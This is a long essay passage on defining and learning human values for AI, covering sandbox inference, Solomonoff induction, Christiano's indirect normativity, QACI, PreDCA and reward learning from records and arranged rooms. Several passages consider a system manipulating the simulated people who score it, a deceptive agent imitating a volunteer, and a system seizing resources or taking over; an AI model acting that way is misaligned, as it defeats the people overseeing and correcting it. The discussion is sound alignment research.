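These traces could contain a lot of information. If the builders choose 100 problems from a catalogue of 10,000, there are about 2⁸⁰³ possible selections, so their choice could carry up to about 800 bits. Most of these bits probably have nothing to do with values. Builders who love their children might well choose the same number theory problems as builders who dislike children, in which case the selection provides no evidence about how they feel about children.

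A system that concluded it had builders could also treat the lack of information about them as a clue. They might have withheld it because they feared the system, which would suggest that they had something to lose, but not what it was. But they might also have been saving money or studying how minds develop in isolation.

The traces also come from an unrepresentative sample. A few programmers build the sandbox, but CEV extrapolates all living humans, and a system with evidence about only those programmers would have little idea how much other people differ from them. It would also have trouble telling what its builders value, as an observer does with Fred, because an odd feature of the simulated world might express something they value or might be a bug.

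### Flickering stars and a falling apple

A system far more intelligent than any human might infer much more from these traces than we can imagine. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how far such inference could go. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people notice stars becoming brighter or dimmer, one every second. They treat each change as a bit and, after about a month and a half, have a grid of 4,194,304 bits. The researchers' two main theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules.

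A second grid arrives ten years later and refutes the automaton theories. The third forces a major revision of the physics people have inferred, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. To make sure people aren't just fitting theories to data they've already seen, they show brilliant students the first 32 rows of a grid and test the students' theories on the other 224. Millennia later, people work out that the objects in the grids include creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach humanity a sign for "rock". They infer that the senders aren't very bright, and begin to guess how the senders evolved and how they think.

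Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that there is a limit to what a given number of bits can reveal, but thinks people come nowhere near it.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023. He takes the claim to be that three frames of the apple would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the system's list, and that a single frame of the apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. He accepts that the system could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple had rotated slightly, for example, the system might infer that it was looking at a three-dimensional object. But later frames would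 add less and less, and the 21st might contain almost nothing that the system couldn't predict from the first 20.

More frames also wouldn't help if the camera couldn't detect the effect in question. According to Newton's law, any two masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, this force would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre. titotal gives about a tenth of that because he doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times as much force.

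If anything, the video would count against Newton's theory of gravity, since it would show two apples falling straight down and not towards each other. To explain this by attraction between masses, the system would have to assume that an object outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. It would be simpler to assume that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. General relativity is even harder to detect. One of the classic tests measured how much the Sun bends passing starlight, which is about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal reveals at the end that his two pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics, and that the software behind them contains neither theory of gravity.

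Part of the disagreement is about what the claim means. If Yudkowsky means only that a system with enough computing power would have general relativity among its hypotheses, he may well be right, but a system that considered every short theory would have listed it before seeing the apple. If he means that the frames would strongly support general relativity, titotal has the better argument, at least about the apple's motion.

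Some of titotal's readers objected that the pictures contain other evidence, such as shadows, colours and drops of water that refract light. The true laws of physics also have to allow for someone who builds a camera and shows the system an apple. A system that could check whole possible universes against all this evidence might favour the true laws without measuring gravity. This is the best defence of the stronger claim, but it requires far more than careful study of a video. The defence is also weaker for a system in a simulated world, where the builders can choose almost any laws that make an apple look right.

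Both examples are more favourable than a strict sandbox, because the aliens were trying to communicate and a webcam shows the real world. Physics is also easier to infer than values, because the same short laws seem to hold everywhere and any falling object is an example of them. Fred's loyalty to his daughter has no effect on how the apple falls.

### Searching every possible world

A system without observations could try to consider every possible world by running all programs and giving shorter ones a higher prior probability. If our universe is computable, one of these programs would simulate it, including Fred. *That Alien Message* describes this method, known as Solomonoff induction, as the theoretical limit of what anyone could learn from evidence.

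But generating every possible description doesn't identify the true one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) gives an extreme example in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. If you write the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) and join them into one endless string, every finite sequence of digits appears somewhere in it, including a complete description of our universe. The string also contains Fred's diary, along with every possible false version. To find the true one, you would have to know its position, and specifying that takes about as many digits as writing out the diary.

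The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* that a trivial program can print all the whole numbers, but singling out one number n takes about log₂ n bits. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* compares this to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which holds every possible book and is much simpler to specify than a library with only some of them.

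Finding Fred is easier in a universe with simple laws than in a random string, because the laws rule out most of the false versions. Suppose the system somehow knew which laws were the right ones and had simulated a universe with 10²² stars. To single out the Sun, it would need

log₂(10²²) = 22 × log₂ 10 ≈ 22 × 3.32 ≈ 73 bits

Hutter includes stars that have burned out, so he counts 3 × 10²² stars, and picking out one of them takes 75 bits. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes another 3, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store fourteen letters of text.

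The mathematics in the sandbox can't supply the 73 bits needed to identify the builders' star, because it would be the same if they lived near another one. The system's own existence could supply some of them. If only one star in a billion has a species that builds computers, a system that infers it has builders can exclude the rest. That supplies about 30 bits and leaves 10¹³ stars. The other 43 bits would have to come from traces of the builders or from something they told the system.

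Even a small leak could contain 43 bits, but Hutter's calculation deliberately leaves out chance. If some physical events are random, the laws and initial conditions don't determine that Fred will be born, let alone that he will hate Steve, and the system needs additional bits for every random event that made a difference. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky supposes that all possible outcomes exist side by side. Finding Earth among them would then take about as much information as specifying the position of every atom on it.

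Hutter also proposes a rule for choosing between theories that shows when traces would be useful. Under this rule, the best theory is the one that reproduces everything the observer has seen with the smallest total length, counting both the program for the universe and the description of the observer's place in it. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps only 2,000.

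Suppose a 500-byte list could cover all the arbitrary features of a sandbox. That list would be shorter than a derivation of the features from a physical universe in which somebody builds the sandbox, so by Hutter's rule the system should conclude that nothing exists outside the sandbox. If the list took 100,000 bytes, a theory with builders might be shorter, unless it needed even more bytes to specify the accidents behind their choices. So if the builders followed Chalmers's advice and removed enough arbitrary features, the system might have no good reason to believe in builders.

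If it did believe in them, it could ask what builders usually want. Perhaps 90% of the species that build computers in its simulated universes care for their young. If it assumed that its own builders were typical, it could be 90% confident that they did too. It would then have reached a probable conclusion about a contingent fact with hardly any data. But that conclusion relies on the prior as well as on mathematics, so it doesn't refute the argument against learning in a sandbox. The programmers chose the prior. If they had based it on a different programming language, different universes would count as simple, and the figure might not be 90%.

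An average over species could reveal only what most species have in common. This might still be useful, because CEV would act on the wishes that nearly everybody shares, and most species probably don't want to be wiped out. But a system that had only this information about us would lack basic facts about our survival, such as our need for oxygen.

### Too little evidence or too little computing power

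Suppose the builders leave the system a note about what Fred wants, encrypted with a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the note. For every possible note of that length, there is a key that would produce it from the encrypted text. The encrypted text contains no evidence about which key is right, so more computing power wouldn't help.

If the builders encrypted the note using an ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key, and the note is reasonably long, then almost certainly only one key decrypts it into sensible text. The system has all the evidence it needs to identify that key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years.

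A system that searched every possible world would lack both evidence and computing power. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* uses 500 bits as a rough figure for the length of the laws of physics. That is much shorter than Hutter's estimate, but there are still about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of that length, and only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The system would also have to run many of these programs through billions of simulated years to see whether anyone like Fred appeared. If detailed models of people are conscious, as Yudkowsky fears, the search would create an enormous number of conscious beings.

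Better methods could reduce the computing needed. Physicists found the laws we know without trying every program, and a very intelligent system might find far better shortcuts. But no shortcut would let it identify which of the 10¹³ remaining stars was ours. Even with unlimited computing power, it would have a list of possible builders and could choose between them only by their prior probabilities.

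But evidence can often save computing power. A system that had Fred's diary wouldn't need to simulate 14 billion years of history to find out what he wrote in it. The builders could provide such evidence by giving the system an archive to read or by including data about particular people in the definition of its goal.

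## Defining human values by formula instead of learning them

If programmers write data about Fred into the definition of a system's goal, the system doesn't have to know what Fred wants before they switch it on. Its goal is right from the start if the definition is right, even if nobody has worked out what the definition implies. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, gives a definition of this kind. For any possible world w,

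U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

A person can write this definition down without knowing the value of U for any world, but a machine can't use it as written because "I" and "an idealised process of reflection" are only English phrases. Several researchers have tried to replace these phrases with mathematics. Fred's values can't be derived from mathematics alone, so each of their designs also needs a source of data about people.

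### A number that nobody can compute

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares such a goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This number has one exact value, but 2^(2^100) has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it.

People can still estimate the size of n very accurately, because a classic theorem shows that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime. But no known method can show whether n is odd or even. Suppose programmers tell a system to give Fred box B if n is more than a trillion, and box A otherwise. The system can hand over box B at once. If they instead tell it to give him box B only if n is odd, the instructions are just as exact, but the system can only guess which box to give him.

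So a system can have a perfectly defined goal and still not know what to do. Whether this happens with human values depends on how many of its decisions require only a rough knowledge of the goal, such as that people don't want to be wiped out, and how many require knowing the details.

### Christiano's construction

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced the English phrases with a recorded brain and an imaginary computer. He wrote most of the essay while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. As he and his readers describe it in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a summary with a long discussion,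 the construction works like this:

1. Researchers record the brain of one volunteer, including what reached it and how it responded.
2. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that explains the recordings. The definition describes a brute-force search through possible models, but nobody has to carry out the search.
3. They define T as an ideal computer that never runs out of time or memory. A Turing machine would do, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
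4. They connect the two on paper. Whatever T displays becomes H's input, and whatever H types becomes T's input. The modelled person can now think for as long as they like.
5. When the modelled person has finished, they enter a number. This number is U, and the system's goal is to make it as high as possible.

The last step can work even though no system can change the result of a calculation, because the calculation may include the system. If the volunteer is Fred, the Fred in the definition could use unlimited computing power to simulate the system, see what it does to the world, and enter 0.9 if he approves or 0.1 if he doesn't. The system can then work out that U is high only if it behaves well. Similarly, a pupil whose examiner can predict every answer still has a reason to write good ones, even if the examiner filled in the mark yesterday. Christiano hoped that the people in the calculation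 could use this one number to control the system's behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

The recordings are the only human data in the definition, and the researchers must collect them before launching the system. They don't have to collect facts about the world or record the other eight billion people. The Fred in the definition would have to recover all of that himself, perhaps by simulating worlds like Earth until he found the right one. His memories would help, because he knows which street he lives on and who Steve is. A system in a strict sandbox has no such memories, so it can't tell the right world from the others. One commenter doubted that Fred would do this, since a search through possible worlds would create many terrible ones, and no moral person would want to be responsible for them.

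The design also lets the volunteer, Fred, make most of the choices that CEV's programmers would have to make, such as whose wishes count. The researchers' main choice is who the volunteer will be. One reader asked what would happen if the system simulated Hitler.

### Alone with an unlimited computer

Readers of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* found many ways the modelled person's reflection could go wrong. One compared it to kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years, the reader argued, the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that anyone with unlimited computing power would probably start by building themselves a very pleasant place to work, and could then create copies of themselves for company or find people in simulated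 worlds.

That reply led to other worries. A person who can program any pleasure may start with an attractive companion and never get round to the problem. Small early decisions about the environment could change every later one. Someone who fills it with copies has to organise a society and stop everyone's values from drifting, which one commenter thought far too hard for one person. Christiano also worried that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. If they were also selfish, they might enter a high number only if the system looked after the people in the calculation rather than the people outside it.

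More accurate recordings wouldn't solve these problems, since a more accurate model of Fred would have Fred's weaknesses too.

Simulating the system is also risky for the modelled person, because the system might behave in whatever way would persuade them to enter a high number. A commenter called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", because the people in the calculation have to keep the AI out. They could do so by not looking at the system until they understood how to look safely, which would be input confinement applied to the people.

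*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes the more basic complaint that Christiano formalised a way to delegate extrapolation to simulated people but didn't describe the extrapolation itself. It proposes that researchers instead find the procedure by which humans decide, idealise it by its own criteria, and give the result to an AI. Christiano wouldn't deny the description, since he wrote that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and delegate whatever philosophy they can to someone with more time. Whether this is a fault depends on whether researchers could finish the philosophy before somebody builds a dangerous AI, and the two sides seem to have had different expectations about that.

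*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the design only appears to avoid value judgements. Perhaps the model should leave out hunger, which makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, but people may sympathise with the hungry partly because they have been hungry themselves. The seemingly technical choice of which bodily sensations H receives is therefore also a choice about what matters in moral thinking. The post also objects that the design replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation. This seems less serious for Christiano's version, in which the modelled person decides when to stop.

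### The shortest program that fits the recordings

The definition of H picks the simplest model that explains the recordings. Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the shortest program reproducing Fred's behaviour may not be a description of Fred.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four kinds of program that would predict what a person types. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. Another simulates the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from the beginning of time. The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. If only the length of a program counts, the larger simulations are at no disadvantage for needing an enormous amount of computing.

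Hutter's estimates suggest that a program for the whole universe could well be shorter than a program for Fred alone. Specifying the laws of physics and Fred's place in the universe would take about 160,000 bits. A brain's synapses can hold 10¹⁵ bits. Even if only one in a billion of those affected what Fred did during the recordings, describing him directly would take a million bits, about six times as many. Including the random events that Hutter leaves out might reverse the result.

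A program for the universe would predict the recordings perfectly, but it wouldn't isolate Fred. Christiano's construction needs a model of Fred that accepts new input, so that T can show him things he has never seen. In the simulated universe, Fred is lying in a scanner on a particular day, and the program doesn't specify how to extract him and connect him to T.

If the shortest program describes some other agent that simulates Fred, the result could be much worse. Suppose this agent has far more computing power than we do and knows that a powerful system's goal depends on its output. It could reproduce Fred's behaviour exactly for as long as the recordings last, then enter a number that suits its own purposes. If it controlled Fred's surroundings, it could also change what the experiment showed without his noticing. This scenario may be far-fetched, but a definition based on the shortest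 program doesn't exclude such programs, even if its writers never considered them.

Penalising long running times might help, depending on the size of the penalty. If each doubling of the running time added one bit, a simulation with 10¹²⁰ steps would receive a penalty of only about 400 bits, far less than the difference of 840,000 bits above. A firm limit on the number of steps would rule out simulations of whole universes, but perhaps not an agent that had found shortcuts. Christiano saw no general solution in such changes.

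More observation might help too. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange about the proposal, he considers the worry that minds are so fragile that a slight mistake would ruin a simulation. He thinks this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a damaged model makes bad predictions and further observations quickly rule it out. If the true model predicts each of Fred's yes-or-no answers with certainty, and a rival gives each one only a 90% chance, then 66 answers reduce the odds in favour of the rival by a factor of 1,000.

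This is a good reply for models that are wrong by accident, but an agent that deliberately copies Fred would predict the next 66 answers as well as the true model does, so those answers would be no evidence against it. The recordings also can't cover the situation in which H has to be accurate, because no volunteer has ever used an unlimited computer. Two models might both fit everything Fred did in the scanner but make different predictions about what he would want after a thousand years with T.

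### Three designs that start from other data

Christiano's definition needs a great deal of data about one person. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, Tamsin Leake's QACI and Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA are later attempts to define an AI's goal mathematically, and they require quite different data.

| Design | Data it presupposes | Who supplies the data | What the system has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's | Recordings of one brain | Researchers, before launch | Which model fits, and what number that person would enter |
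| MetaEthical.AI | A complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it | Whoever could build such a model | What each brain believes and values, and how to idealise it |
| QACI | One large file, and a way of describing possible worlds | The person who makes the file, and the programmers | Where the file is, and what would have followed if its contents had been different |
| PreDCA | The system's own observations | The world, through the system's sensors | Who its users are and what they want |

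Ku's design is the most demanding. It assumes unlimited computing power and a world model detailed enough to include the causal processes in every adult's brain. For each brain, the system looks for a decision procedure, made up of beliefs, values and rules for acting on them, that matches the brain's causal structure, summarises the person's behaviour compactly, and makes the person as reasonable as the first two conditions allow. The system works out what the person should value by applying their own standards for revising their values. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* describes this as deriving an idealised, rational utility function from the inconsistent imperatives in an actual brain.

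Matching the brain's structure gives Ku's system an advantage over an observer who sees only behaviour. But compactness alone would favour the degenerate pairs of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so the definition relies heavily on the condition that people should be interpreted as reasonable. Ku writes this normative assumption directly into the definition.

A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. In Ku's design, a person's most fundamental standards determine how the system idealises that person. The commenter thought these standards leave actual moral views largely undetermined, and that those views depend heavily on people's surroundings, especially on what earns them status. Many people may be in social circles that reward them for refusing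 to reconsider their views. If Ku's system took that refusal for a fundamental standard, it would leave their views unchanged when idealising them. The same could happen to a volunteer in Christiano's design, though he would at least have a thousand years away from his social circle.

Leake, who founded the research organisation Orthogonal, avoids modelling a brain at all. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person puts a large random file, the question, on a computer. After a fixed interval, they save a second file, the answer. The definition then specifies a function:

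QACI(q) = the answer file that the person would have saved if the question file had contained q

To evaluate the formula, the system would find the question file inside a mathematical model of the world, replace its contents with q, run the model forward and read Fred's answer. Fred's brain is part of the model, so nobody has to scan it. If one interval isn't long enough, Fred can answer with a new question and his notes, which go to Fred as he was on the first morning. With an interval of one day, a thousand years of thought would take about 365,000 such steps, and Fred would age no more than a day in any of them. In the last step, he returns a rule for scoring the system's actions.

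The file serves as an address. A particular sequence of 1,000 random bits has one chance in about 10³⁰¹ of appearing at any given place by accident, so even a short file would pick out one computer in a universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the file contains no information about Fred, so all the facts about him have to come from the model of the world, which QACI gets from a simplicity prior over possible worlds.

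The main objection is that the system might find the file in the wrong place. Computers make backups, so the definition has to specify which copy counts. It also has to limit how the system may read the file from physical matter, because any rock contains the file under a complicated enough code. Leake's definition favours simple ways of locating the file. This brings back the hazard of the agent that simulates Fred, because the simplest world that contains the file might be one in which somebody else has copied it and is waiting to supply the answers.

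Kosoy's design, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), puts no data about particular people into the goal. The system first looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from running by acting differently. Fred qualifies if he could have left the switch off. Agents that nobody wants the system to serve might also qualify, such as whoever is running a simulation that contains it. The classification step is supposed to exclude them. The system then works out what its users want and helps them get it.

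To infer what they want, it compares what a person does with what random policies would do. In simplified form,

score of a goal = log₂(1 ÷ share of random policies that achieve the goal at least as well as the person does) − length of the goal's description in bits

Suppose one random policy in a billion would find as many diamonds as Fred does, and the goal takes 12 bits to describe. One in a billion is about 30 bits, so the goal gets 30 bits of credit and its score is about 30 − 12 = 18. A reward of zero for everything gets no credit, because all policies do equally well under it. A reward function under which Fred always does the worst thing also gets none, because every other policy does at least as well as his. The reward function that treats whatever Fred does as right gets a lot of credit. But it takes about as many bits to describe as Fred's whole policy, and if simple policies are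 the most common among the random ones, the length of that description cancels the credit.

PreDCA addresses all three degenerate pairs by assuming that people are better than chance at pursuing fairly simple goals. The main objection, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make to reward functions in general, is that a single score may not capture what people value. Also, a goal that explains Fred's behaviour today, including his plans for Steve, isn't necessarily what he would want after reflection, so PreDCA might give him a very capable assistant without extrapolating his volition.

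Confinement hinders PreDCA more than the other designs. MetaEthical.AI could in principle run in confinement, because its builders have already given it a model of the whole world. A confined PreDCA system would have to identify its users from its own code and any other traces of them that its builders had left.

### Reasoning about a goal without computing it

Christiano didn't expect a system to calculate U. As a commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* put it, the system only has to reason about the likely output of the program in the definition, not run it, so it could start on weak hardware. People can already do some of this reasoning. They are fairly sure that the person in the calculation wouldn't reward torture, and Christiano hoped that a system able to reason as well as people would be sure of it too.

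Another commenter invented a case to show why it might not be. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a string of digits from which nobody can, in practice, recover the file. Suppose the researchers replace the brain recordings in the definition with their hash, made long enough that no other recordings would match it, and add an instruction to search for the recordings that do. H, T and U stay the same, so the system's goal does too. The researchers would still be fairly sure that U rules out torture, because they know the hash came from a human brain. The system would have a string of apparently random digits, and it couldn't reach that conclusion from the definition unless it could break the hash.

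Christiano answered that the system needn't rely on the definition. Once it noticed that people are good at predicting one another, it could adopt their methods or ask them. The commenter replied that the system would need a usable model of a human before it could reason about people as people do, and that it wasn't clear what the system could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The commenter doubted that even the unscrambled recordings would be enough for a system with only 100 times the computing power needed to simulate one brain.

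The objection about questions seems too strong, because a system that knows English can ask Fred about torture without a formal definition, just as a child can. But it needs contact with people to learn English and to ask Fred, so a system that has only the definition can do neither. The definition puts the data about Fred in the system's goal instead of its sensory input. This guarantees that the goal is about Fred, but not that the system can understand the data. It might never extract from a brain scan what a visitor could learn by talking to Fred for an afternoon.

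A hash might still be useful to builders who want to keep a system ignorant of human psychology for a while, as Chalmers recommends. They could seal the system in with the hash, which would fix its goal while it knew almost nothing about people, and give it the recordings when they trusted it more. The system could do little for anyone before then, but once it had the recordings, it could check them against the hash to confirm that nobody had substituted recordings of a different brain.

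Its ignorance might also be dangerous if it could act. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and one commenter feared that a system that wanted to know U might use up the universe to compute it. Others pointed out that a system pursuing CEV could begin in the same way, because it too would start with a goal it didn't yet understand. One of them was less worried, because a system clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. The same commenter thought it more likely that a system with realistic computing power would never manage to do anything at all. Both outcomes become less likely if the system starts with a rough idea of what people want, but none of the four definitions includes one.

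The recordings would also become out of date. One reader asked what would happen when people had changed themselves beyond recognition, since H is a model of a brain from the past. Christiano replied that H only starts the process, and that the modelled person can go on to simulate whatever people later become. The reader objected that the system only reasons about those simulations without running them, and that this presumably becomes harder the further people move from the brain in the recordings. If Fred has a daughter ten years after his scan, the Fred in the definition could use his unlimited computer to find out about her, but the real system has to rely on approximations and would need somebody to tell it about her.

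In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano moves some way towards this view. He thinks nobody should specify values directly, because descriptions based on a model of a mind or on language are too weak for that. They may still be good enough to convey an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", together with advice such as asking people when the time comes. An error in the description then does less damage, because people can correct the system later. A sealed system couldn't ask people, so it would have to look for the answers in what they had already written.

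## What written records and observed behaviour can teach

A system that can't ask Fred anything might still have his letters, a list of his purchases and a photograph of his kitchen. These are examples of three sources it can learn from without conversation: writing, records of choices, and the places people have arranged to suit themselves. Each provides some of the inputs that extrapolation needs, but contains far more about some people than about others.

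| Channel | What it carries | What it leaves out | Whose lives it over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Beliefs, reasons, regrets and ideals; facts about the world; arguments that changed people's minds | Whatever people thought too obvious, or too dangerous, to write down | People who can write, have the time to do it and use a widely published language |
| Records of choices | What people do when it costs them something | What they believed and which options they noticed | Customers of businesses that keep records, especially customers with money |
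| The arranged world | What people maintain, repair and take care not to break | Anything they wanted but had no time, money or power to bring about | Owners, builders and rulers |

The last column matters because CEV also covers infants and uncontacted tribes, who write nothing and have no bank accounts.

### Records of choices

Companies keep enormous records of people's choices, but what is useful to a business may be a poor guide to what people want. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix, which once ran a competition to predict how people would rate DVDs, later found that what people watched was more useful for its business than the ratings they gave, and based its recommendations on viewing. They also describe an experiment that compared clicks on links with people's own ratings. Some of the clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they were looking for, so a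 system that treated every click as a sign of what people wanted would have given these people more of the same trouble.

A choice also reflects the chooser's state of mind at the time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of someone who eats a doughnut after saying they wouldn't want to. A system that infers rewards from such choices will mix the person's preferences with their hunger, biases and mistaken beliefs. For example, if Fred always shops just before dinner, a system that learns from his receipts will overestimate how much he values crisps.

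People have the same difficulty when they watch one another. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), human observers gave several different explanations for a few choices made by agents who might have false beliefs or biases. A statistical model that allowed for such errors gave a similar range of explanations, which is probably as much as anyone can expect of it.

Payments give some information about how strongly people want things. But someone's last £5 may reflect a stronger wish than a millionaire's £1,000, so the system would also have to know how rich each person is.

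### Reading an arranged room

People's homes are evidence of what they want, even if nobody saw them arrange anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a robot could use this evidence. In the paper's example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go round it.

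Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference in four steps:

1. Take a candidate reward function, for example one that rewards reaching a door and penalises broken vases.
2. Work out how a person with that reward function would act, assuming the softmax rule for mistakes.
3. Consider every past in which such a person ends up with the room as the robot finds it, and add up the probabilities of those pasts.
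4. Adjust the reward function until this total is as high as possible.

If s₀ is the state of the room and θ stands for the reward function, the total in step 3 is

p(s₀ | θ) = sum over all possible pasts of p(past, s₀ | θ)

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and always had two equally short routes, one of them over the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have survived with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she cared but took the wrong route 1% of the time, it would have survived with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So the unbroken vase favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 900 to 1. After a single crossing, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1.

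This works only if Alice had a chance to break the vase. Shah and colleagues also tried a room in which the vase was nowhere near her route. The robot learned nothing about vases and broke it. When they didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered other routes she might have taken, some of them past the vase, and it avoided the vase.

Another test environment had three apple trees and a basket, which was empty at the start and held two apples when the robot arrived. Without any instructions, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and kept picking them. Two rival methods, which penalise the robot for changing things, left the apples on the trees. In a third environment, one of Alice's two batteries was gone and her toy train was still running. The algorithm correctly concluded that she wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly concluded that she didn't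 want batteries, because either wish would have left almost the same scene.

This was an early result in tiny grid worlds. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, since the robot was given an exact model of its world and a list of the features that might matter. Without that information, a robot could not easily distinguish what people had done from what would have happened anyway. The method also misses preferences that were satisfied without anyone acting on them. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

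Later work made the idea more general and somewhat more practical. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a kind of choice. If a carpet lies on the way to somewhere people often go but is still untrodden, they have in effect chosen to keep it clean, so a robot should keep off it too.

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. For larger ones, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to estimate what probably happened just before a given moment. Their algorithm uses these estimates to simulate backwards from the observed state to a starting point. It then simulates how someone with the candidate reward function would act from there, and corrects the reward function until the two histories match. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg,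 the algorithm learned to reproduce the balancing, though the task was easier because the snapshot included the speed of every joint.

Lindner and colleagues had to learn the relevant features from other data because, they explain, one state contains too little information to show which features matter. A system that tried to learn them from one state might reward only that exact state, which would be much like the degenerate reward function under which whatever Fred does is right.

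Researchers have since applied the idea to tidying up. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot puts new objects away in a partly filled room, using the current arrangement and earlier observations of how the same user arranged things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) distinguishes four considerations behind such arrangements: spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense. Any of these could explain why a mug is beside the kettle, and where the mug should go if the kettle moves depends on which explanation is right.

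The state of people's surroundings doesn't show what they would have liked but couldn't manage. Lindner and colleagues imagine Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The problem would be much worse for a system that looked at the whole world, because many people live with polluted rivers and leaking roofs that they would change if they could, and the system would mistake the effects of their poverty for their preferences.

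### What text adds

Bob could correct the mistake by leaving a note apologising for the mess. Fred might write in his diary, "I asked for box A because I thought the diamond was in it, and I should have checked." Unlike his request, this entry states what he wanted, what he believed and what he now regards as his error.

Written regret works like a label on a choice, and people write other kinds of label too. Someone who explains that they shouted at their children because they hadn't slept attributes the shouting to tiredness rather than to their values. In the formal models, this means assigning it to the planner rather than the reward function. Ideals label whole patterns of behaviour, as when Fred writes that he hopes to stop hating people. The reasons people give show how to apply an old value to a new case. Judges classify actions as deliberate, careless or forced, and novelists describe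 characters' motives alongside their actions.

Text also fills some gaps in the other channels. An AI can learn from a biology textbook that people need oxygen. Letters and memoirs record which arguments changed somebody's mind and who made them, so they provide some evidence about how people influence one another.

But many of the labels are wrong. Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, which is an excuse, but it would look sincere in a letter. Letters from people who knew how long Fred had hated Steve would help the system, but it would still need a normative assumption about whom to believe. Armstrong's imaginary alien, for example, read plenty of human writing but trusted the wrong parts.

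A system must also understand what it reads. Gorman and Armstrong imagine someone who searches the internet for "Should I be worried my nose is still dripping from the fight last night?" A service that estimated the spread of flu from search terms might have counted this search as a case of flu. Current language models are unlikely to make that mistake. Researchers have begun to measure how much these models can infer about particular people from what those people say about themselves.

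### Simulating a thousand people

The best-known test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which Park, Zou and colleagues revised in 2026 using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours on their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Park and colleagues then gave the language model different amounts of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would.

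The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, and they repeated the survey two weeks later to see how often people gave the same answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
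| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and political leaning | 60.4% |
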